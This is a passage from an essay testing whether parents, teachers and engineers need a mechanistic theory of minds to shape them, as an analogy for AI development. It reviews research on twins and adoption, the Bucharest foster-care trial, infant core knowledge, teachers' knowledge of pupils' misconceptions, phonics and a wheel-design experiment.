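Developmental psychologists replied in two papers in 2000. Maccoby (2000), in *Parenting and Its Effects on Children*, accepted that genes matter a great deal but objected to treating parents' influence as whatever is left over after genes are accounted for. Collins, Maccoby and colleagues (2000), in *Contemporary Research on Parenting*, described a study that followed children from infancy. Difficult, impulsive babies tended to receive harsher parenting at age four, and that harshness predicted aggression and rule-breaking in early adolescence even after accounting for the baby's temperament. If the temperament is genetic, this whole sequence counts as a genetic effect in a twin study, even though a parent could have interrupted it by being less harsh.

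Maccoby also cites research in which Gerald Patterson and a colleague assessed boys in grade school and again as adolescents. Changes in how parents treated the boys were strongly related to the boys' chances of arrest, even after allowing for how antisocial they had been at the start. A defender of Harris could answer that the boys' behavior was already getting worse and that this changed how their parents treated them. On her website, Harris replied to Collins and colleagues that adoption studies measure the net effect of everything that children in one home share, and that the supposed effects of parenting disappear in those studies.

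That reply holds only for the kinds of home that adoption studies include. Agencies screen adopters, so very few adopted children grow up with violent or destitute parents. Collins and colleagues report an estimate that recent adoption studies had sampled a range of family environments about 67% narrower than normal. Correcting for this, according to the estimate, could raise the share of variation due to the home by as much as half. Harris's ally David Rowe had limited his claim to parents in "most working to professional-class families".

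A more basic problem is that a correlation measures how people rank relative to one another, not their average level. Height has a heritability above 0.9, but as Collins and colleagues point out, people born in Japan were on average considerably shorter than their grandchildren who grew up in the United States. The home can shift average intelligence in the same way. Kenneth Kendler and colleagues reported in 2015 on 436 sets of Swedish brothers in which one brother grew up with his biological parents and another with adoptive parents, who were usually better educated. At 18, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher on average. A twin study will also find no effect of feeding and holding babies if every family in the population does both, however much children need them.

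### Children without families

To find out what a child needs, researchers have to study children who went without it. Romania had many such children, because the Communist government had restricted contraception and abortion and encouraged poor families to leave children in state institutions. Tens of thousands still lived in institutions in 2001, when American researchers and Romanian officials began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the only randomised trial comparing foster care with institutional care.

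*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* describes how researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 who had serious medical conditions. They drew identifiers from a hat to assign the remaining 136, aged 6 to 31 months, half to foster families and half to the usual care. Foster care barely existed in Bucharest, so the project recruited and funded a network of 56 families. The authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and the project did not keep any child in an institution for the sake of the study. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* reports that the researchers also followed 72 children of the same ages who had never lived in an institution. Because assignment was random, neither genes nor foster parents' preference for easy babies can explain differences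 between the foster care and usual care groups.

The project tested the children repeatedly until they were 16 to 18. Across all the tests, the foster group scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than the usual-care group on IQ and 0.28 higher on physical growth. Symptoms of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child seeks no comfort from anyone, were 0.61 lower. These gaps stayed about the same as the children grew up. The effect on aggression and rule-breaking was smaller, at 0.15, and could have been due to chance. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence about competence and attachment than about good character.

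Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) report IQ scores at age 18 in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*. The foster group had a mean IQ of 73.5 and the usual-care group 64.7, compared with 94.8 for young people who had never lived in an institution. The gap between the first two groups probably understates what a family does for a child, because all but 13 of the usual-care children had also moved to families by then. The comparison is therefore largely between getting a family early and getting one late. Differences in the quality of care, as rated by observers in early childhood, accounted for about half of the effect on IQ. This result is less certain because children were randomly assigned to foster care or usual care, not to different levels of care quality.

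The development of about 165 Romanian children whom British families adopted after the government fell in 1989 suggests how long a child can go without such care. According to *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, those who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that those who had spent longer often had lasting difficulties, including inattention and overfamiliarity with strangers, although their intelligence mostly recovered by adulthood. The children weren't randomly assigned, but almost no children had left the institutions before 1989, so adopters can't have been choosing among those whom earlier families had passed over.

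Parents are therefore indispensable, which studies of ordinary families alone could not have shown. This doesn't make them the source of the mind's design, just as an oak needs soil and water but doesn't get its plan from them. Premise 3 also requires that parents supply much of the resulting mind's structure.

### What the child supplies

Children learn a great deal that nobody sets out to teach them. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, attributes the speed of this learning partly to at least six systems of core knowledge, which operate from birth or soon after and deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The systems contain very general information, for example that objects are solid and move along continuous paths. Children use this information to learn the particulars of wherever they live.

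Some of the evidence comes from animals whose experience researchers can control. In the 1950s Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk built a "visual cliff", a platform between two sheets of glass, with a surface just beneath one sheet and far below the other. When they put rats kept in the dark from birth on the platform, the rats avoided the side that looked deep on their first exposure to light. Cats reared in the dark began to avoid it after a few days, even though all their experience on the glass indicated that both sides were safe.

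Human infants need subtler tests, which rely on their tendency to look longer at things that seem new to them. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the two visible ends moved together, the infants later looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had seen the ends as parts of one object. When the rod stayed still, they showed no preference. An adult would have seen a single rod in both cases, so infants seem to use their own rule about motion rather than a weaker version of adult perception.

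Infants also seem to understand something about care. In 2022 Ashley Thomas and colleagues, including Spelke, showed infants and toddlers a puppet that took bites from the same orange slice as one woman and played ball with another. When the puppet then seemed upset, the children looked first and longest at the woman who had shared its food, as though they expected her to help. Their parents are unlikely to have explained to them that people who share saliva tend to be close. Experience still plays some part. Susan Johnson and colleagues found in 2007 that one-year-olds with secure attachments looked longer at a cartoon parent that abandoned its crying child than at one that came back, while insecurely attached infants did not.

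Language is the clearest example of a child acquiring something the parents never had. Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport studied a deaf boy, whom they called Simon, whose parents had learned American Sign Language only in their teens and made frequent mistakes. Simon saw hardly any other signing. His parents formed the parts of verbs of motion correctly roughly 70% of the time, but by the age of seven Simon got nearly 90% right, much like children with fluent parents. He had picked out the most frequent pattern in their inconsistent signing and made it a rule. He did less well with certain handshapes, where his parents' signing was too erratic to have a clear majority pattern.

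In Nicaragua, children built most of a language this way. Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other until a special school opened in Managua in 1977. The teachers concentrated on Spanish and lip-reading, without much success, while the pupils pooled the gestures they had used at home. Ann Senghas and colleagues later asked signers who had joined this community at different times to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured while speaking showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and the first generation of signers mostly did too. Those who had joined later, as young children, usually made one sign for the rolling and another for the descent. All languages divide events into separate elements that can be recombined, and here the youngest learners introduced this feature without a model.

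The linguist Derek Bickerton thought the same thing had happened many times on plantations. Workers without a common language communicated in a pidgin, a makeshift speech with few words and little grammar. Their children grew up speaking a creole, a full language. Because creoles in distant places mark tense and other features of the verb in similar ways, Bickerton concluded in the 1980s that children had supplied the grammar from an innate programme. Many specialists reject this account. Claire Lefebvre traced much of Haitian Creole's grammar to Fongbe, a West African language that many enslaved people spoke. Sarah Roberts found in old records from Hawaii that the creole there developed over two generations, among people who often still knew their parents' languages. Michel DeGraff objects to treating creoles as a special kind of language. Nicaragua is better evidence of what children contribute,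 because the deaf children there had no access to the spoken language around them.

These findings weaken premise 3 for perception, basic reasoning and grammar. Parents who have no idea how these skills work can still raise children who have them, because children inherit the machinery for acquiring them. Values are a less clear case. The twin results leave room for the home to affect social values, and no child inherits a particular religion or code of manners. But a child might still inherit a readiness to care what other people think, without which much of what parents say would have no effect.

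### What parents know

Parents lack a mechanistic theory of minds, as premise 2 says, but they do have everyday mindreading, and some are better at it than others. To measure this, researchers often film a parent playing with a baby and count the parent's remarks about what the baby thinks or feels. If the baby keeps touching the parent's watch, saying that it finds the watch interesting counts as accurate, and saying that it is bored with it counts as a misreading. Researchers can then compare these counts with how secure the baby's attachment is. In the standard test of attachment, the parent leaves the baby in an unfamiliar room for a few minutes, and observers note whether the baby seeks comfort when the parent returns and then settles.

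Zeegers, Colonnesi and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Matters*, pooled data on 974 parents and infants and found a correlation of 0.30 between parents' mindreading and secure attachment. In a larger set of studies, sensitivity, meaning how promptly and suitably a parent responds, correlated with attachment at 0.25. Together they explained 12% of the variation in security. Mindreading still predicted attachment (0.24) after controlling for sensitivity, and only a small part of its effect (0.07) came through more sensitive behaviour.

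Misreading a baby seems to matter more than rarely commenting on its thoughts. Misreadings correlated at 0.45 with insecure attachment, while accurate remarks correlated at only 0.26 with secure attachment. Zeegers and colleagues suggest that a parent who seldom comments on the baby's thoughts may still understand the baby and show it in other ways, but a parent who often misreads them probably doesn't understand the baby. However, few studies had counted misreadings, and only 39 of the 974 parents were fathers.

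These are correlations, so they could in principle reflect genes that parents and babies share, but here the twin evidence favours parents' influence. Caroline Bokhorst and colleagues reported in 2003 that the shared environment accounted for about half of the variation in infants' attachment security and genes for almost none. The effect may not last, since Pasco Fearon and colleagues found in 2014 that genes accounted for about 40% of the variation among adolescents and the shared home for very little. This fits Harris's view that parents have most power over how a child behaves towards them. *Tempering Temperament* lists language, school readiness and academic performance among the other outcomes that later studies link to parents' remarks, but those studies are also correlational.

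Trials give better evidence, since they change what some parents know and leave others as they were. In the Netherlands, Dymphna van den Boom chose 100 unusually irritable babies from poor families and visited half of the mothers three times to help them notice and answer their babies' signals. At 12 months, roughly two-thirds of the babies whose mothers were visited were securely attached, compared with about a quarter of the others. Most programmes have much smaller effects. In 2003, Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues pooled the results of 70 studies and found an average improvement of about 0.33 standard deviations in parents' sensitivity and 0.20 in attachment security. Short programmes that coached parents in specific behaviour worked better than long ones that tried to change how parents thought about relationships.

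John List, Julie Pernaudet and Dana Suskind (2021) tested more directly whether learning about child development helps parents. In one trial, low-income parents watched short videos at their babies' check-ups about how early conversation and play affect learning. In another, parents received similar information over six months of home visits, along with feedback on recordings of themselves with their child. Both programmes changed parents' beliefs, but the home visits did much more for children's skills. Parents who know that talking to a toddler helps know a regularity, and that knowledge apparently does more good when someone also shows them how to talk with their child.

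Coaching can affect character too. Marion Forgatch and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group of recently separated mothers of young boys a 14-session course in encouraging good behaviour, setting limits and keeping track of what their sons were doing. Over the next nine years, the sons of mothers who had taken part had fewer arrests. The course taught the mothers which responses tend to produce which behaviour, but not why. The finding on arrests also counts against Harris's strongest claims, since boys are seldom arrested for what they do at home.

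Ordinary knowledge may not be enough when a child's development has already gone wrong. The foster parents in Bucharest had help from social workers, who consulted American clinicians. Part of the advice was about interpreting a child's behaviour in light of its time in an institution. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that psychological therapy or special educational support was associated with greater improvement among the Romanian children in Britain, even after allowing for how long each child had spent in an institution. The University of Amsterdam's *Parental mentalization strong predictor of healthy infant parent attachment* (2018) notes that few programmes yet try to improve parents' mindreading, although early results are promising.

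### Mistaken theories of children

Many parents have explicit theories about children, and these theories contradict each other. The anthropologist Robert LeVine and his colleagues studied the Gusii of Kenya, whose mothers kept their babies close and soothed them quickly but rarely talked to them, because they thought babies couldn't understand. According to the anthropologist Alma Gottlieb, the Beng of Ivory Coast believe that babies have recently come from an afterlife where people understand every language, so adults talk to them often. At least one of these beliefs must be false, yet both Gusii and Beng children learn to talk and grow into capable adults.

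In most of the societies David Lancy surveys in *The Anthropology of Childhood*, adults seldom play with small children or give them lessons, and they expect children to learn by watching and joining in with work. He considers the constant stimulation and instruction provided by educated Western parents historically unusual. These differences are strong evidence that parents can bring up a child without a correct theory of childhood. But customs can contain knowledge that no individual has worked out. LeVine argued that Gusii care suited a place where many infants died, because a mother who carries her baby everywhere soon notices when it falls ill. She benefits from following the custom whether or not she knows the reason for it.

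Experts with a theory of child-rearing have sometimes given worse advice than custom did. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, believed that experience conditions nearly everything in a child's character. From the 1920s to the 1960s, as Maccoby recounts, behaviourists treated the infant as close to a blank slate. In *Psychological Care of Infant and Child* (1928), Watson applied this view to affection, which he thought would train children to be dependent and unhappy. "Never hug and kiss them," he told parents, and he recommended a handshake in the morning. He had no trial to support this advice. In the late 1950s, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys a choice between a wire figure that supplied milk and a cloth one that didn't, and they spent most of their time clinging to the cloth. By then Watson had written that he regretted the book because he hadn't known enough to write it.

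A theory of autism did more direct harm. The psychiatrist Leo Kanner, who described the condition in 1943, first suggested that it was inborn, but he remarked on how cold many of the parents seemed. By 1949 he was comparing the children's homes to refrigerators that never defrosted. Bruno Bettelheim, who ran a residential school in Chicago, went further in *The Empty Fortress* (1967), blaming autism on parents who wished their child did not exist and recommending that the child live apart from them. Some of the parents Kanner and Bettelheim saw may well have been reserved. But a child who doesn't respond to affection can make a parent seem distant, and a reserved parent may have a mild form of the same inherited trait. Bettelheim had no comparison that could distinguish these explanations from his own.

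In 1964 the psychologist Bernard Rimland, who had an autistic son, published a book arguing that the cause of autism was biological. Kanner told a meeting of parents in 1969 that he acquitted them of causing their children's autism. Susan Folstein and Michael Rutter tested the biological explanation in 1977 by studying 21 pairs of twins in which at least one twin was autistic. Both twins were autistic in 4 of the 11 identical pairs and in none of the 10 fraternal pairs. The sample was tiny, but much larger twin studies have since confirmed that autism is highly heritable.

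A mother in 1930 who ignored Watson's advice and picked up her crying baby relied on custom and her sense of what the baby was feeling, and she was right to. An untested theory can be worse than none, but a tested one may still help. Folstein and Rutter's evidence against the blame that experts had placed on families came from a controlled comparison rather than parents' everyday experience.

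## Education: which knowledge of minds helps a teacher

Premise 2 is that parents and teachers succeed without a detailed theory of how minds work. Researchers can test this more directly in schools than in homes, because pupils sit tests and researchers can find out what their teachers know. If teachers differ in what they know about minds, their pupils' results should show which knowledge helps. Some animals also teach, probably without knowing anything about minds.

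### Teaching among animals

In 1992 Tim Caro and Marc Hauser, who study animal behaviour, defined teaching by its effects. An animal teaches if it changes its behaviour only in front of a naive observer, is worse off for doing so or at least gains nothing immediately, and so helps the observer learn something more easily. *The cultural evolution of teaching* contrasts this with the definition many psychologists use, which requires the teacher to intend the pupil to learn. An animal can meet Caro and Hauser's definition without knowing that its pupil has a mind.

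Nigel Franks and Tom Richardson of the University of Bristol showed in *Teaching in tandem-running ants* (2006) that a small European ant meets it. An ant that has found food leads one nestmate there. The follower keeps stopping and turning round to learn landmarks, and the leader waits until the follower taps it from behind. According to Scientific American's *Teacher Ants Show Students the Way to Food*, leaders reach the food four times faster alone, but followers find it more than a minute sooner with help.

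The leader ant doesn't need to know whether its pupil has learned anything, or even whether it has a pupil. Richardson explained in a news story reposted by the blog Phase Portrait (2006) that the leader carries on if an experimenter removes the follower and taps the leader with a hair at least twice a second. In *Robotic communication with ants*, Franks, Podesta and colleagues (2022) replaced the leader with a pin tipped with scent glands from dead ants, which a motorised frame moved from the old nest to a new one. A person with a joystick slowed the pin whenever the follower paused. The odds of getting home again were about three times as high for ants that had followed the pin as for ants that the experimenters had carried to the new nest with forceps.

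Meerkats teach a more dangerous skill, which is how to eat scorpions that can kill them. Adults give young pups dead or disabled prey and older pups more live prey. When prey escapes, the adult catches it again about a quarter of the time and brings it back for the pup to try again, according to Science News Explores' *Feeding School for Meerkats*. Caro and Hauser call this "opportunity teaching", in which the teacher puts the pupil in a situation where it can learn (discussed in Hoppitt et al., 2008). Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe tested whether the practice helps by giving some pups live scorpions without stings for three days and others an equivalent amount of hard-boiled egg. The pups that had practised were better at handling a live scorpion afterwards.

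The adults seem to go by the sound of the pups' begging. Susan Milius reported in *Science News* that when the researchers played the calls of nearly grown pups to a group with young ones, the adults delivered more live prey. The calls of young pups had the opposite effect in groups with older pups. A simple rule linking prey to calls is enough to explain this behaviour, though meerkats may still have some idea of what a pup can do. Thornton (2010), in *Identifying teaching in wild animals*, counts the pied babbler, a bird, as a third well-supported case of teaching. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* reports little evidence of teaching in chimpanzees. If teaching depended mainly on mindreading, chimpanzees should be better teachers than ants. Biologists think teaching evolves where pupils gain a lot from a lesson and would struggle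 to learn alone.

These animals can each teach only what natural selection has shaped them to teach. A meerkat couldn't work out a new series of lessons for an unfamiliar prey, and an ant can't discover why a follower got lost. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that people often choose a way of teaching because they believe it will help, even if no history of success has shaped it. People can therefore teach algebra, which their ancestors didn't need, but they can also teach badly for decades because they are mistaken about how pupils learn.

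### What teachers believe about the brain

Many teachers hold mistaken beliefs about the brain, which researchers call neuromyths. Dekker, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Neuromyths in Education*, surveyed 242 teachers in Britain and the Netherlands and worried that such beliefs would affect their teaching. Others proposed adding neuroscience to teacher training, though nobody had shown that teachers with fewer false beliefs taught better.

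In *On the Irrelevance of Neuromyths to Teacher Effectiveness*, Horvath, Donoghue and colleagues (2018) asked 50 teachers who had won national or international awards in Britain, the United States and Australia to judge 15 statements about the brain, most of them false. They compared the answers with those of 865 trainees and other teachers in four earlier surveys. The two groups differed reliably on only 2 statements. In both groups, 48% believed that we use only 10% of our brains. Most teachers in both groups also believed that pupils learn better when lessons match their preferred "learning style", such as visual or auditory (84% of award winners and 93% of the others).

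Both exceptions were about when children can learn. Only 20% of the award winners thought that children can no longer learn certain things after a critical period, compared with 51% of the others. They were also less likely to believe that a child must master one language before starting another (10% against 33%). A teacher who thinks it is too late for a pupil might stop trying, so these beliefs could matter, but Horvath and colleagues were reluctant to draw strong conclusions from these differences.

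The study is weaker than its title suggests. Fifty people are too few to reveal small differences, and the gap on learning styles narrowly missed the strict threshold the researchers set because they tested 15 statements at once. Part of the comparison group came from Greece and Turkey, where none of the award winners worked. Awards are also a poor measure of teaching, and as Horvath and colleagues say, the judges may have believed the same myths. Answers to the 15 statements barely correlated with one another, so the questionnaire may not measure any general knowledge of the brain.

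*Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a 2021 review, found no data showing that false beliefs about the brain lead to poor teaching or hinder pupils' progress. It also describes a study by Krammer and colleagues in which trainee teachers' beliefs were unrelated to their own grades as students, though those grades don't measure how well they teach.

A teacher's false belief about how students learn, such as the belief in learning styles, might do little harm. In 2008 Harold Pashler and colleagues found almost no properly designed study that supported matching lessons to styles. In 2024 Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger pooled 21 studies and found a modest average benefit, but only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the pattern needed to support the theory, in which each type of learner does best with a different type of lesson. But a teacher who believes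 in learning styles may explain fractions in words, draw them and then cut up a paper circle, which gives the whole class three explanations. The belief does harm if the teacher decides that a "visual learner" needn't read much.

Horvath's survey of award-winning teachers therefore supports premise 2. People can apparently teach very well while being wrong about basic facts of neuroscience. But the survey didn't cover what these teachers knew about their own pupils.

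### What teachers know about pupils' mistakes

Sadler and Sonnert (2016), in *Understanding Misconceptions*, describe a study they published with three colleagues in 2013. They gave 20 multiple-choice questions on physics and chemistry to American pupils, mostly aged 12 to 14, at the start, middle and end of a school year. The teachers answered the same questions and also predicted which wrong answer their pupils would choose most often. The results cover 181 teachers and 9,556 pupils.

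One question asked what happens to the wax when a candle burns. Only 17% of pupils knew it turns into invisible gases, while 59% thought it all melts and drips to the bottom of the holder. On 12 of the 20 questions, at least half of the pupils who answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer, which the researchers counted as a strong misconception. Teachers answered those 12 questions correctly 82.5% of the time but predicted the most common wrong answer only 42.7% of the time.

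The table shows how much pupils improved over the year, in standard deviations of their scores on the first test.

| What the teacher knew | Questions with a strong misconception | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not the right answer | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| The right answer | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| The right answer and the common mistake | 0.56 | (not applicable) |

A teacher's knowledge of the subject was enough when pupils had no strong misconception, but it made almost no difference when they had one, unless the teacher also knew what they were likely to think.

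Sadler and Sonnert didn't assign knowledge to teachers at random, so the better teachers might simply have known more about every topic. Two findings count against this. Years of experience didn't explain the results, and a teacher's knowledge of one topic did little for pupils' learning of another. For example, a teacher who understood electrical circuits and the usual mistakes about them had no particular advantage in teaching chemical reactions. However, a teacher who spends more time on circuits may both learn the common mistakes and get better results. The teachers were also volunteers. The 27% of pupils who did badly on a few reading and mathematics questions made no significant progress on the misconception questions, whoever taught them.

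*The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge*, a study of 2,749 high-school biology pupils, found the same pattern and measured how it changes with the strength of the misconception, defined as the share of all wrong answers that went to the most popular one. At a strength of 0.4, pupils did no better with teachers who knew the right answer and could predict the mistake than with teachers who knew only the right answer. At the highest strengths, pupils of the teachers who could also predict the mistake were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, a gap of 0.48 standard deviations. These pupils did better on questions with stronger misconceptions, perhaps because a popular mistake gives a prepared teacher something definite to argue against.

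Trials give better evidence of cause and effect. In 1989 Thomas Carpenter and colleagues randomly assigned 40 first-grade teachers to a four-week workshop on how young children solve addition and subtraction problems or to a control group. The workshop didn't tell teachers what to do in class. Those who attended listened more to how their pupils reached an answer, and their pupils became better at solving problems. Later trials of this approach have had more mixed results. Kramer et al. (2024) report that training middle-school teachers in the science they were about to teach had no effect on how much their pupils learned, while building principles from laboratory research on learning into the curriculum had a small positive effect. The null result for subject training is compatible with Sadler and Sonnert's findings, because the teachers they studied already knew most of the answers and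 so had little to gain from such training.

Horvath's findings and Sadler's are compatible because they concern different knowledge. A teacher who is wrong about how much of the brain we use can still teach a good lesson on candles, but one who doesn't know that most of the class thinks the wax has merely dripped may never think of weighing the candle and its holder before and after it burns. To predict a pupil's mistake, a teacher needs everyday mindreading, like a parent's guess at what a baby wants, and knowledge of the mistakes that recur year after year, but not a mechanistic theory. A teacher who knows that pupils expect heavier things to fall faster can plan a lesson around that expectation without knowing how a brain forms or stores it.

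### Goodman's theory of reading

In reading, a theory about inner processes changed how teachers taught. In 1967 the American education researcher Kenneth Goodman told a conference that reading is a "psycholinguistic guessing game". He thought that readers sample a few cues from the page, predict what comes next from grammar and meaning, and look again only if the prediction fails, rather than identifying letters and words exactly and in sequence. According to The Reading Ape's *The very peculiar case of Goodman, Smith and Clay* (2019), Goodman's paper quickly gained wide influence over reading instruction and went on to appear in eight anthologies.

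If skilled readers mostly predict, as this theory claims, then phonics, which is practice in turning letters into sounds, trains children to do something that good readers avoid. By the same reasoning, a child who reads "pony" for "horse" has kept the meaning and so made a better mistake than one who reads "house". Goodman's ideas became the basis of whole language, a movement that wanted children to learn to read largely by reading real books. Many teachers also adopted a method now called three-cueing, in which a child stuck on a word looks at the picture, asks what would make sense and perhaps checks the first letter.

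Goodman had some evidence from 1965, when he asked 100 children in the first three grades to read a list of words and then a story containing them. In the story, first-graders read correctly almost two-thirds of the words they had missed on the list, and third-graders more than four-fifths. But every child read the list first, so they had already practised the words before reading the story. In 1991 Tom Nicholson repeated the experiment in New Zealand, balancing the order of the list and the story. Context still helped the younger and weaker readers, but good older readers gained little or nothing from it.

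In the 1970s, Keith Stanovich and Richard West had similarly found that weaker readers depended more on context than good readers did, the opposite of what they had expected. They timed people reading a word aloud after a sentence that either suggested it or didn't. Good readers recognised the word from its letters so quickly that they didn't get much help from the sentence. Context is also unreliable. Philip Gough and colleagues found that even with unlimited time, skilled readers could guess only about one word in four from the preceding text.

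Eye-movement recordings also count against the idea that readers sample the page. Keith Rayner and others showed that skilled readers look directly at most of the longer words and skip mainly short ones such as "the". But they skip predictable words more often and look at them more briefly, so prediction plays some part. Readers also need context to understand a sentence and to tell whether "lead" is a metal or a verb. In *All Language Understanding is a Psycholinguistic Guessing Game*, Bever extends Goodman's phrase to speech as well as print, and questions the common view that a reader only has to decode print and can then rely on the ordinary understanding of speech. But even if listeners guess constantly, a child still has to learn which word the letters spell.

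Martin Kozloff argues in his polemic *Rhetoric and Revolution* that if whole language rests on a flawed account of reading, the teaching derived from it is probably flawed too. This is a reason to suspect the teaching, but belief in learning styles shows that teachers can hold a false theory and still teach reasonably. Researchers have to compare whole-language teaching with another method to find out whether it is worse.

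### What phonics achieves

In 2000 the US National Reading Panel pooled 38 studies that compared systematic phonics, which teaches the links between letters and sounds in a planned order, with other reading instruction. Children taught systematic phonics scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. The effect was 0.55 when teaching began in kindergarten or first grade and 0.27 when it began later. The effect on reading comprehension was 0.51 for beginners but only 0.12 for older children.

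Other researchers reanalysed the evidence and got smaller figures. Gregory Camilli and colleagues estimated 0.24 in 2003, after allowing for other differences between the programmes. In 2006 Carole Torgerson and colleagues used only randomised trials. They could pool just 12, and found an effect of 0.27 on reading words accurately. Their estimate for comprehension was similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

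Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, published a more thorough critique in 2020. Many of the panel's comparison groups had received less systematic phonics, and others had received none. Bowers argued that comparisons with this mixture can't show that systematic phonics works better than the less systematic kind that whole-language teachers often included. He also found no clear evidence that compulsory phonics had improved reading in England. Jack Fletcher and colleagues replied that the many reviews consistently favour explicit phonics, even if its advantage is modest and depends on what else the school teaches. Bowers doesn't defend guessing from context, but he wants researchers to test other alternatives, such as teaching how English spelling reflects meaning, as in the "sign" in "signal".

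A further objection is that the gains fade. Sebastian Suggate's 2016 analysis of reading programmes, with follow-up after about 11 months on average, found that the benefits of phonics tended not to last, whereas those of teaching comprehension lasted better. Stephen Machin, Sandra McNally and Martina Viarengo studied England's gradual introduction of phonics training for teachers and found sizeable gains at ages five and seven but none on average at eleven. The gains did last for children from poor families and for those who didn't speak English at home.

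A simple model helps to explain why phonics matters most at the start. In 1986 Philip Gough and William Tunmer proposed that

*R* = *D* × *C*,

where *R* is reading comprehension, *D* is the ability to decode printed words and *C* is the ability to understand the same language when spoken. Each runs from 0 to 1. A beginner with *D* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.8 has *R* = 0.16, and raising *D* to 0.6 triples that to 0.48. An older child with *D* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5 has *R* = 0.45, and even perfect decoding would raise it only to 0.50. That child needs vocabulary and knowledge of the world more than phonics.

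Governments have mostly sided with phonics. England has tested six-year-olds on it since 2012, and the share who met the expected standard rose from 58% that year to 80% in 2025. New Zealand, where Marie Clay developed the Reading Recovery programme for struggling beginners, has required state schools to teach "structured literacy", which includes systematic phonics, since the start of 2025. The share of children there who met the expected standard in a phonics check after 20 weeks at school rose from 36% in the first term of that year to 58% in the third. More children have learned what these checks test, but the checks don't measure whether they understand more of what they read.

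About 40 US states have passed laws on reading instruction since 2013. California followed in October 2025 with a law that supports training in such methods but doesn't require every district to adopt them. Its schools also had to begin screening young pupils for reading difficulties in the 2025–26 school year. Supporters of these laws usually point to Mississippi, which rose from 49th among the states in fourth-grade reading in 2013 to 9th in 2024. But Mississippi also sent coaches into schools and held back third-graders who failed a reading test, which keeps some of the weakest readers out of the fourth-grade results for a year. Its eighth-grade average was about the same in 2024 as in 2013, although the national average fell. The law as a whole may well have helped, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from phonics.

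Reading Recovery pupils made large gains in a randomised trial in American first grades. But when Henry May and colleagues followed pupils to third and fourth grade, those who had just qualified for the programme scored 0.19 to 0.43 standard deviations lower than those who had just missed it. The researchers lost track of many pupils, and the programme includes much besides guessing from context, so this doesn't settle what went wrong. One possible explanation is that guessing works only while books are short and illustrated.

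Teachers could choose phonics without a theory of word recognition. In 1967, the same year as Goodman's paper, Jeanne Chall of Harvard published a review of decades of classroom comparisons and concluded that early, systematic teaching of letters and sounds usually gave better results. Many teachers passed over this regularity for a more appealing account of what happens in a reader's mind. A better account later explained it. By sounding out a word a few times, a child links its spelling to its pronunciation and meaning and can soon recognise it at sight, so adults who never sound out familiar words may still have learned them that way. This account also suggests where phonics will stop helping, which Chall's comparisons alone could not explain. But it covers only a small part of one skill, and a teacher can apply it by following a well-designed programme without ever having heard of it,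 much as Turing expected a machine's teacher to rely on someone else's design.

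## Improving tools without knowing why they work

Nobody designed the minds of children and pupils, but an AI system is an artefact. Someone might therefore reject the comparison with parents and compare AI developers with engineers instead, assuming that engineers understand what they build. But engineers have often lacked that understanding, and the makers of some very important machines worked largely by experiment and couldn't fully explain the results. If engineers can generally manage without a theory, line 5 of the argument from parenting could be true even if premise 4 is false.

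### How small changes add up

People can improve a tool without knowing why it works by varying the design, keeping whichever version works best and passing it on, much as breeders do with animals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a continuing debate about how much of human technology developed this way. Some researchers think makers need a mental model of cause and effect to predict which changes will help. Others think traditional tools are often too complicated for anyone to work out, and that people arrive at them by copying whoever does best.

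If a maker tries *n* designs at random and keeps the best, that design will on average beat *n*/(*n* + 1) of all possible designs, which is 83% after five tries and 96% after 25. Beating 96% may not be enough for a complicated tool, because nearly all possible designs are useless. A bow with ten adjustable features, each with 12 settings, could take about 62 billion forms. A maker who copies a working bow and changes one thing at a time avoids most of the useless ones.

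### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues published an experiment that reproduced this process in a laboratory in Lille. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in the chain. Each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did.

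The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. The moment of inertia is a measure of how hard it is to set the wheel spinning:

*I* = Σ *m*ᵢ*r*ᵢ²,

where *m*ᵢ is a mass and *r*ᵢ its distance from the axle. Because the distance is squared, moving a weight twice as far out makes it count four times as much, so weights close to the axle make a faster wheel. But if the top weight and the one on the downhill side sit further out than the others, the wheel is off balance and gets a better start. The fastest wheel is a compromise, since moving any weight outwards also increases the inertia.

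After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in inertia and five in centre of mass. Someone who guessed would average 3.3 correct answers.

The average speed on a student's last trial rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which shortened the run from about 29 seconds to about 25. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement. The average test score hardly changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47. The test required no physics. A student could answer all the inertia questions by knowing only the regularity that weights near the axle make a faster wheel. If the test was sound, the chains improved the wheel without gaining even that knowledge.

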